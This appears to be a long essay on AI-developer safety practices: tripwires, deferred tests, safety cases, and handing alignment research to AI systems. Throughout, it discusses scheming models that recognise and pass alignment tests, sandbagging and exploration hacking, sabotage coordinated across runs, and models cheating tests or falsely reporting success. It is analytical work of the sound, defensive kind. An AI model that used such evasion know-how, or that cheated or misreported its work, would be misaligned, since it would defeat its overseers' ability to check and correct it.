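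Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may also take more improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task that takes people ten times as long is always harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people half an hour turned out to be hardly any harder for the AI systems than tasks that take about two minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If difficulty also levels off somewhere between 32 and 100 hours, a modest improvement could carry a model across most of the safety margin at once.

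A tripwire also depends on which model is measured. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, stresses that companies have internal models stronger than the ones they sell. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he also points out that Anthropic's acceleration is hard to see from its public models alone but clear when its internal models are included. This gap reduces the margin of a tripwire tied to public models.

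Finally, someone has to establish how the time horizon relates to the danger. A model with a 32-hour horizon fails half of its 32-hour tasks but will complete some 100-hour ones. Long horizons on software may also overstate what a model can do elsewhere. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the feared capability needs that kind of judgement, models may reach 100 hours on METR's scale well before they have it. Nobody has shown that 100 hours, or any other number, is the right limit. A developer can use the arithmetic to decide how far ahead of its limit to place the tripwire, but setting the limit remains a judgement about the target system.

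### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, the best-known tripwire in the industry, defined levels of capability and the protections each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing training and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. The company removed that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

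The response was the part that failed. It had been weaker than it looked for some time, because a footnote in the policy contained an escape clause. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its protections if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. In February, Anthropic also dropped an earlier threshold, for models that could do the job of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, reaching it obliged the company to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy kept only the more distant threshold, for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

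Anthropic's main reason is the problem Karnofsky raised in 2024. If one developer stops and the rest do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the work on the new version.

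The second reason is more relevant to designing tripwires. A pause would have been so expensive that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. Anthropic also took and interpreted the measurements, so this incentive could influence the results.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. Dropping the pause makes it more likely, they argue, that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that publishes a report admitting to a high risk will attract less attention than one that stops work. Many people had taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Williams and Freund also thought that, if the trouble is collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. (In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei,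 did propose legislation, including a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next.)

They came to a more favourable view, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The company could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option. The escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk, whether or not that was true. The new policy replaced the promise with regular risk reports, which also cover some internal models, and a public list of safety goals with dates. Anthropic does not call these goals hard commitments, and it still sets them and judges its own progress.

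Their argument is persuasive about honesty but less reassuring about safety, because the pause was the only response that did not depend on the company solving the problem in time.

### A threshold met on expectation

The surviving threshold was soon in use. Under the July version of the policy, Anthropic counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated if three conditions hold. It must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automated research must plausibly be a substantial reason for the faster progress. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

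Twice the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw a private version whose figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be about a 76-fold gain instead of 81. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the company was to its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR thought the public version understated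 the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

METR (2026) had already criticised the measurement in May, when it reviewed the previous risk report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the wording of its questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

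In the autumn, METR examined Anthropic more closely. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and reviewing internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

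| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR, on the combined index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, same index with other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement in November | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

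A threshold of 2 lies well inside most of these ranges, so the index alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold. That would fall short of the threshold if only AI's share counted, but Anthropic requires only that the doubling be substantially due to automation.

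METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that it had relied on redacted material. Outsiders can therefore read the conclusions but cannot examine much of the evidence behind them.

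Anthropic's position changed in just over two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's filing for its stock market listing. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety documentation covers a single model and the filing covers where the company's research is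 heading.

### What the expectation clause bought

Benchmark scores reflect research already done, so a developer that waits for them to show a doubling will act late. The wording "observe or expect" worked because it let the company declare the threshold met based on a forecast, giving it some of the margin that the lead-time calculation calls for.

A tripwire that relied only on outside forecasts would not have been triggered for most of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to Mowshowitz, and Lifland and colleagues call the acceleration "very unexpected". Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because forecasts for future models were redacted. The filing does not specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

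Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold had already been crossed, so no forecast was needed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, and she had neither taken part in the assessment nor seen the redacted evidence. Her more important point is that this threshold comes late. Capability depends on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers have to do 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times because faster research uses up the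 easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Running the same model backwards makes the problem with the margin clearer. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, algorithms improve √3, or about 1.7, times as fast. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example, the overall pace rises only to about 1.4 times the baseline. That is within the range METR gets just by changing its analysis, so a tripling of research productivity would barely show up in the index.

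An earlier condition on research productivity would leave more time, and Anthropic wrote in its policy that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure. But the obvious way to measure productivity is to ask the researchers, and METR had criticised the company for relying on such self-reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, which might be a better measure.

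The response looks like the weakest part of this tripwire. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the security projects, logging, alignment assessments and reports in the table above, but does not require it to slow down. One related goal was already complete. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 6 the company had built an automated system for attacking its own safeguards and compared it with the outside hackers it pays to find weaknesses. An if-then commitment is supposed to work this way, with the protection ready before the capability arrives, but this goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. For the rest, Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

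Anthropic kept the authority to decide throughout. Under its policy, the threshold is met when the company determines that it is. METR could publish its disagreement, which has some value, but apparently nobody outside the company could do more. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic declared this threshold met, based on a forecast, less than nine months after it stopped promising to pause. The timing may not be a coincidence, as it fits the company's claim that the old response discouraged it from declaring anything. Companies do seem more candid about reaching a threshold when the required response is lighter, though one case cannot prove this. But if a company declares a threshold met readily because little follows, the tripwire has solved only half of the problem.

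### A model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

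This time, the measurement led somebody with the authority to stop a release to do so. It is the clearest success of the three cases. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which suggests that the decision was not an exception.

The decision was a tripwire in the full sense only if OpenAI had written down a passing mark before it saw the results. It would then have been binding in the way that Anthropic's old pause was meant to be. If managers instead looked at the results and decided that they were bad enough, the tests served as a signpost, and different managers with a tighter schedule might have read them differently. Falling short of "company standards" could describe either case. Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic assesses its own work also applies to OpenAI here.

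OpenAI's response was also less disruptive than the open-ended halt to development threatened in Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI gave up one release and had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November, as Mowshowitz's *AI #195* records. A company is more likely to carry out a response that delays it by only weeks. But withholding a model from customers does not by itself stop the company from using it internally, and Anthropic names internal use as the setting where sabotage by a misaligned model is most plausible in the near term. Karnofsky's worry that such training teaches a model to pass the tests would also apply if OpenAI trained the successor against the failures it had found.

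### Why capabilities are easier to wire than motives

OpenAI's tests caught a model whose misbehaviour was visible. A developer that assumes its models will not scheme needs a tripwire for misbehaviour that the model hides, which is much harder to set.

Suppose the invented scheming test from earlier were used as a tripwire. If schemers never recognised it, it would trip for 80% of them. If they recognised it 90% of the time, it would trip for only 8% of them and, by accident, for 5% of honest models. A company that halted a release every time would then mostly halt honest models, and would soon start to explain the alarms away. Recognition is becoming more common. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI investigators explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell them apart, often because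 the surroundings look fake or the temptation looks planted.

A model can also cheat on a capability test by doing badly on purpose, but the developer has more ways to catch this. It can train the model on the task to draw out the ability, as researchers do with password-locked models. It can also compare the score with the trend from earlier models, since a new model that does much worse than a smaller predecessor needs explaining. There is no equivalent check on a model that behaves well, because good behavior is the result everyone hoped for.

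Time horizons also grow steadily enough that a developer can calculate a safety margin, meaning how far before its limit to act. Bad behaviour has shown no such pattern from which to calculate a doubling time. In the UK institute's malicious-code scenarios, the failure rate fell almost to zero from one Mythos model to the next and rose across three OpenAI models. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that a model's relevant tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case a tripwire might give no warning however early it was set.

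A developer can partly avoid this problem by basing the tripwire on what a model could do if it were scheming. Anthropic's sabotage threshold works this way. It covers systems with enough access and skill that they could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage if something directed them to, whatever their actual motives. With such a tripwire, the developer can tell when its plan begins to depend on the models not scheming. It then needs a response that works even if they are, such as limiting their access.

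A company can also set a tripwire on its own ability to monitor its AI systems. Anthropic proposes measuring, among other things, how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on its systems. A company could plant harmless acts of sabotage among its agents' work each month and restrict the agents if its monitors caught fewer than a fixed share. It could also stop counting passes on an alignment test once models recognised the test more than a fixed percentage of the time. Both measurements can be made on models that exist now, though neither would reveal a hidden motive.

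## Deferral: scheduling the test for a later stage

Explicit deferral means planning to test an assumption later. The developer records that the assumption is untested, when it will run the test, and what it will do if the assumption fails. A developer with only a tripwire has decided how to respond to a warning, but may still have no plan to find out whether its assumption is true.

A developer explicitly defers a test when it writes down when it will run the test and doesn't assume a pass in the meantime. Suppose a developer cannot yet test whether its oversight method will work on much stronger models. If the researchers intend to test it eventually but nobody writes down when, they have silently postponed the test, and nobody will notice if the right moment passes. If the company plans its next three years as though the method had already passed, it is treating the assumption as true.

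Deferral is different from deference to AI, which means handing safety research and decisions to AI systems. A company can defer a test without trusting an AI, or hand its research to an AI without having listed its assumptions. But the two often go together, because many developers hope that AI systems will solve the problems they have put off. Those developers are also assuming that the systems will do the work well and honestly, and that assumption needs its own record.

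### What to write down

The record below continues the example of the developer whose human judges use a second model's criticisms to help them grade models' work. The numbers are again invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The judges can tell good research from bad when a project would take an expert a month |
| Why the developer cannot test it now | No model can yet do such projects reliably |
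| Stage at which it can | The first internal model that completes month-long projects half the time, before anyone uses it to build its successor |
| Test | The model attempts 200 problems that scientists solved after its training data ends. The judges must reject at least 80% of its wrong answers and accept at least 90% of its right ones |
| Work that depends on the assumption | Training the successor on the judges' grades, and using the model for safety research that nobody else checks |
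| Action if it fails | The head of safety stops both, and the model does only work that people or computers can check |

The stage is defined by a capability rather than a date because nobody controls when the capability arrives, but the developer should still estimate when it will. If METR's trend continues from 27 hours, public models will handle tasks that take a working month, about 160 hours, in a little over nine months, and the developer's internal models will get there sooner. The developer has until then to collect the problems, recruit the judges and rehearse on weaker models.

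The work that depends on the assumption is the easiest entry to leave out. A developer that lists this work can move some of it after the test, and knows what it would have to undo if the test fails.

Someone also has to keep the deferral record up to date, because a new model or method may remove the reason for waiting. Safety cases need the same upkeep. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and AI researchers have borrowed the practice from industries where accidents kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises these researchers for mostly using safety cases to justify systems they have already built, whereas engineers in those industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

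A developer filling in the record for the assumption that models will not scheme gets stuck on which stage to enter for the test. Waiting for the target system does not help, because a scheming system could pass the test too. The most accurate entry might be "when researchers have a tool that reliably finds concealed objectives", but that has no date and may never happen, so scheduling a later test may not resolve the assumption.

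### Bumpers

In bowling, beginners can put up bumpers that keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Samuel Bowman, applies the idea to early AGI. Bowman doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt to align a model will succeed. He would rather they concentrated on noticing when it has failed. His plan has seven steps:

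1. Start with a model that has learned to predict text.
2. Train it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
3. Audit it several times along the way, using many methods in parallel.
4. If an audit finds a warning sign, look for the likely cause.
5. Rewind the training as far as necessary and try again.
6. Repeat until the warning signs stop. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, change the plan and explain why alignment looks intractable.
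7. Release the model gradually and monitor it, returning to step 4 if serious signs appear.

According to Bowman, the key hypothesis behind this is that if an early AGI system is misaligned enough to cause irrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal that before the harm happens. He also predicts that the loop will end after a reasonably small number of rounds and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned, though he is not certain of any of these claims.

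His main evidence in 2025 was that researchers had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that would clearly have escaped thorough testing. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because researchers would not have seen misalignment that escaped every test.

Developers can already test part of the hypothesis. Bowman proposes that a red team with full knowledge of the bumpers build a deliberately misaligned model, optimised to get past them all and then take a fake action that looks severely harmful. If the red team succeeds, the bumpers have a gap. The developer learns less from a failure, because the team has tried only a few of the many ways a model can be misaligned.

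Repeating the loop can also make its tests less reliable, because each round may select for models that merely avoid the warning signs, as in Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the bumpers might repeat the loop thousands of times without much damage, while one with only two or three bumpers could be unlucky after a few rounds.

Many failed rounds are a bad sign even if no model is getting better at evasion. Suppose an aligned model gets past all the bumpers 95% of the time and a misaligned one 5% of the time. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, the first pass takes about two attempts on average, and the model that passes has a 95% chance of being aligned. If only one attempt in 20 produces an aligned model, the first pass takes 10 or 11 attempts on average, and that chance is only 50%. A developer that gets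 its first pass on the tenth attempt should suspect that its training rarely works, and trust the pass less.

Bowman's plan is clear about the assumption and the action, since it tells developers when to give up, but it is vaguer about when to run the test. He expects the hypothesis to start failing once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning, especially about AI safety. Developers would recognise that point from capability tests, red-teaming and warning signs in earlier models, but he sets no threshold. He hopes that early AGI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then.

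### A safety argument with empty boxes

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried writing a safety case before looking for the evidence to support it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for AI research. Each task would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in an offline data centre and sends back something like a research paper, after which staff reset the data centre. The paper focuses on the danger of sabotage, such as faked results.

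The company trains the agent by having copies of it debate. One copy breaks its answer down into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges settles the smallest claims, so nobody has to assess the whole answer at once. The safety case depends on four claims.

| Claim | Proposed evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | Further training brings little improvement | Proof that the agent is not avoiding some winning arguments so that training won't reinforce them |
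| An agent that debates well is mostly correct | Mathematical proofs, and trial debates with human judges | Evidence that the judges' systematic errors are small, and that small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer |
| The agent stays mostly correct in use | Training continues on the agent's real work | Evidence that the updates come often enough |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | A count of the bad actions that sabotage would take | Assurance that the agent cannot coordinate across runs |

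The first claim has the largest gap. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a rewarding strategy. They suspect this is the main way training could go wrong, but they call that view mostly a hunch and left its evidence box empty. They also left the box empty for the assumption about small errors in the probabilities. There is a proposed test for judges' mistakes, but they expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts.

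The researchers have, however, made the scheming assumption easier to schedule for testing. If the judges' rewards are mostly accurate, a developer only has to show that the model is not giving up large rewards, without defining scheming or searching for it. One suggested check is to keep one debater as it is and train its opponent harder. If the first debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. Nobody knows whether such checks will be good enough, and the researchers strongly expect to need new ways of looking inside models, but they could at least try to measure a model's unclaimed reward.

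The fourth claim depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, about 1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage takes 30 bad actions. One run produces about 10, which is too few. If the agent could coordinate its bad actions across three runs, it would have enough, so the argument only works if the data centre is reset between runs.

That arithmetic works only if a few errors cannot do great harm. Buhl and colleagues expect this condition to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems, in which case the last two claims would also fail. They hope that a less dangerous system could do essential alignment research in the meantime.

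They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. As a deferral record, their sketch describes the assumptions and the missing evidence in detail, which most plans don't. A developer using it would still have to decide when each piece of evidence is due and what to do if it doesn't arrive.

### Leaving later problems to AI researchers

Both plans, like DeepMind's, end by handing the hardest problems to AI systems. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sets out the case for doing so. It focuses on an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do the same job. It may be much easier, and the MVP would then provide fast and plentiful help with the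 remaining problems.

Humans might still check an alignment MVP's work. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which humans no longer contribute meaningfully to the work's safety or quality.

The plan can fail even if the AI is honest. Expert-level research may not be enough to solve the problem. Even if it is, the developer may run out of time or give the research too little computing power. The developer may also never get good research out of a capable AI, because the field offers too few examples to learn from, nobody does the tedious work of setting the AI up, or people cannot tell whether its research is good.

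Carlsmith thinks that last difficulty varies with the type of research. He is fairly optimistic about automating experiments on alignment, because people have a good record of judging experimental science, where claims lead to predictions that someone can check. He is less optimistic about what he calls conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. His model for this is philosophy, where disagreements last for centuries. Assembling a safety case is partly conceptual.

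Carlsmith's answer is to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the tools for judging the rest. Thousands of AI researchers could test oversight methods, study how training generalises and try to decode models' internal activity. This order is sensible, but it still requires conceptual work at the start, because somebody must judge whether the AI experimenters are safe to use. Carlsmith accepts this and is cautiously optimistic that people can do that work without much AI help. At every stage, a person will usually be able to check a flaw that an AI points out, but not its assurance that there are no others.

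Carlsmith sees three possibilities if the AI might be scheming. The early AIs that do research may turn out not to scheme, developers may be able to detect and prevent scheming, or they may use possible schemers only for work they can check thoroughly. He says getting alignment research from AIs that really are scheming should scare us, and that if developers do it at all, they should do it only until they have enough research to rule out scheming.

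Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, goes on to full deference. The AIs would do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and deciding strategy, while humans kept control of long-term questions such as how to govern the Earth. Greenblatt sets three main conditions:

- The AIs are not scheming.
- They do careful, honest work even on confusing tasks that nobody can check.
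- They are wise, which includes forming sound judgements where they get little or no feedback.

Imperfect AIs that are good enough will make their successors more trustworthy than themselves, and those successors will do the same. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this happens the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists but does not know how hard it is to reach. He thinks a reasonable target is the judgement of the best human safety researchers. If the AIs start from a good position, he puts the chance that they would manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers.

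In giving that 90% figure, Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming and other problems that could make behavioural tests very misleading. He says that avoiding scheming is a large share of the difficulty, so a developer that cannot establish the first condition should not rely on his figure.

Greenblatt would hand over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to supervise. He also worries that developers will keep scaling their models while putting off preparations for the handover because the idea of a handover sounds frightening. He thinks this silent postponement would be bad, but he would welcome a slowdown that gave people time to prepare.

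### Each generation vouches for the next

The handover will probably happen more than once. Bowkis and colleagues sketch a programme in which people first establish that one system, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps them gather evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 helps with Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. If each step is small, the current system should be able to do the research needed for the next one.

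They describe three ways for this to go wrong and worry most about the third. First, if Agent 0 is scheming after all, it can sabotage the evidence about its successors. Second, the agents could find no way to align the next system, but then everyone would at least know it and could stop. Third, honest agents could produce a convincing safety assessment with a mistake that nobody notices.

In the 19th century, most physicists wrongly assumed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. They could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but AI developers may not have that much time to correct a false assumption, because they might discover it only after deploying a misaligned system.

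Current models also give reason to worry about honest mistakes and ordinary cheating. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, according to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite. People can catch many of these cases now, but errors that survive training on human approval will tend to be the hidden kind Wentworth described.

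Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) considers an AI that does six-month tasks faithfully but intends to defect once it has the job of creating its successor. Good work on six-month tasks would not reveal that intention. Clymer hopes that researchers could detect the AI's thoughts of defecting, or that a varied group of AIs could notice and repair one another's failures.

The risk adds up over the generations. The table shows the chance that every handover succeeds.

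| Chance that each handover succeeds | 5 handovers | 10 handovers | 20 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

If each of ten handovers independently has a 95% chance of success, there is a 40% chance that at least one fails. To be 95% sure that all ten succeed, a developer would need about a 99.5% chance of success for each.

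The table's figures are based on handovers that are independent and equally risky, but both assumptions may be wrong. In Greenblatt's basin, each generation makes the next handover safer. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves with each handover, the chance that all ten succeed is 90%. If alignment instead gets harder as systems grow more capable, and the chance of failure rises steadily from 1% to 10%, the chance that all ten succeed is 57%.

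The handovers may also share a weakness, like the correlated tests discussed earlier. Suppose every safety assessment relies on one theory of how models behave, the theory has a 95% chance of being right, and all the handovers succeed if it is. The chance that the whole series succeeds is then 95% instead of 60%. But if the theory is wrong, the developer may get no warning. If failures had separate causes, a failure somewhere in the series would be more likely, but a later generation would have some chance of noticing an earlier mistake.

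Scheming creates a different kind of dependence between generations. If Agent 4 is scheming, its evidence about Agent 5 is worthless. If Agent 4 also arranged for Agent 5 to scheme, Agent 5's evidence about Agent 6 is worthless too. A favourable report from Agent 9 is then no evidence that the earlier handovers went well.

### What a developer gains and loses by waiting

The best reason to defer a test is that the later evidence will be better. Karnofsky's lab mice problem, that the models available for study were too weak, has eased since 2022. A developer testing models for sabotage that year would have learned much less for its money than it could now. Research labor is also getting cheaper as AI agents take over more of the experimental work. Deferral also fixes a problem with the ordering rule, which puts assumptions that have no test at the end without specifying when that will be,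 by setting a stage for the test.

The drawback is that the test may come when the developer has strong reasons to want a pass, with a powerful new model, competitors close behind and years of work that depends on the result. Bowman expects judgements about warning signs to depend partly on how much risk other companies are already taking. Greenblatt would hand over to AIs once that looked better than the alternatives, and he notes that doing so could be extremely risky if time is running out. Both are reasonable ways to choose among bad options, but they can lower the standard for passing just as the test becomes possible.

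Dependent work makes a failure harder to admit, and a better test does not solve this. Suppose an assumption has a 30% chance of being false, the test detects a false one 90% of the time, and the company acts on a failed test only 60% of the time. The chance that it goes ahead on a false assumption is

0.3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 13.8%.

A perfect test would reduce this only to 12%. Keeping the imperfect test but always acting on the result would reduce it to 3%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer should put more effort into making sure it acts on the result than into improving the test. It can give the decision to someone who does not own the dependent work, and it can delay as much of that work as possible until after the test, so that less is at stake when the result comes in.

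### Sixty to ninety days

A developer can also try to guarantee time for the test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes a legally required waiting period after a company trains a significantly more capable model. The company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make the period much longer. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

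Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's commitment not to use a model that advances the frontier for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. The company describes this commitment as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the difference between 14 and 60 days to investor pressure to keep pace. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had fallen below their initial price the week before.

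Two analyses estimate how much each wait would delay later milestones.

| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The first two rows come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), and the last from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both used modelling by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

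These estimates fall well short of what Amodei had hoped for. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down so that work on risks could keep up, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants it longer, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the only sensible choice is to stop the car. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

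The wait before a deferred test must be long enough for the test to be completed. METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic would fit into 90 days but not into 60, and its review of the August risk report would have come too late for either. Fourteen days is much better than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, but too short for an outside investigation like METR's.

A company could also let the whole period pass without testing anything. A waiting period becomes a deferral only if the company has decided which tests to run during it and what result would keep the model out of research when it ends. Anthropic's other step comes closer to this. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If it is not satisfied with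 its progress on safety and security by January, it will wait longer. Lifland estimates that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. But it does set a stage for the decision, January, and an action, waiting longer, that is a sacrifice for the company. The decision will still depend on what Anthropic counts as satisfactory in January.

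## How much to stake on an assumption that stays untested

A deferral record sometimes has no stage listed for the test, as with the assumption that models will not scheme. Even when a stage is listed and development reaches it, the only available test may be one that a bad system could pass. The developer still has to decide whether to go ahead, go ahead with some protection, wait for better evidence, or not build the system.

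### The value of waiting

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a similar choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to develop wilderness that nobody could restore afterward. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth in its natural state, leaving it alone has extra value because they can still develop it later.

*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Suppose a road is worth 50, and the forest in its way will turn out to be worth either 20 or 70, with equal chances. The forest is worth 45 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the road and gets 50. A planner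 who first finds out what the forest is worth builds the road in one case and keeps the forest in the other, for an average of 60, so waiting is worth up to 10.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) turned this into a rule that investors should make an irreversible investment only when they would lose more by deferring it than they expect to gain from what they would learn. AI developers make choices of this kind too. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back, and a company that lets a model build its own successor may not be able to undo the result.

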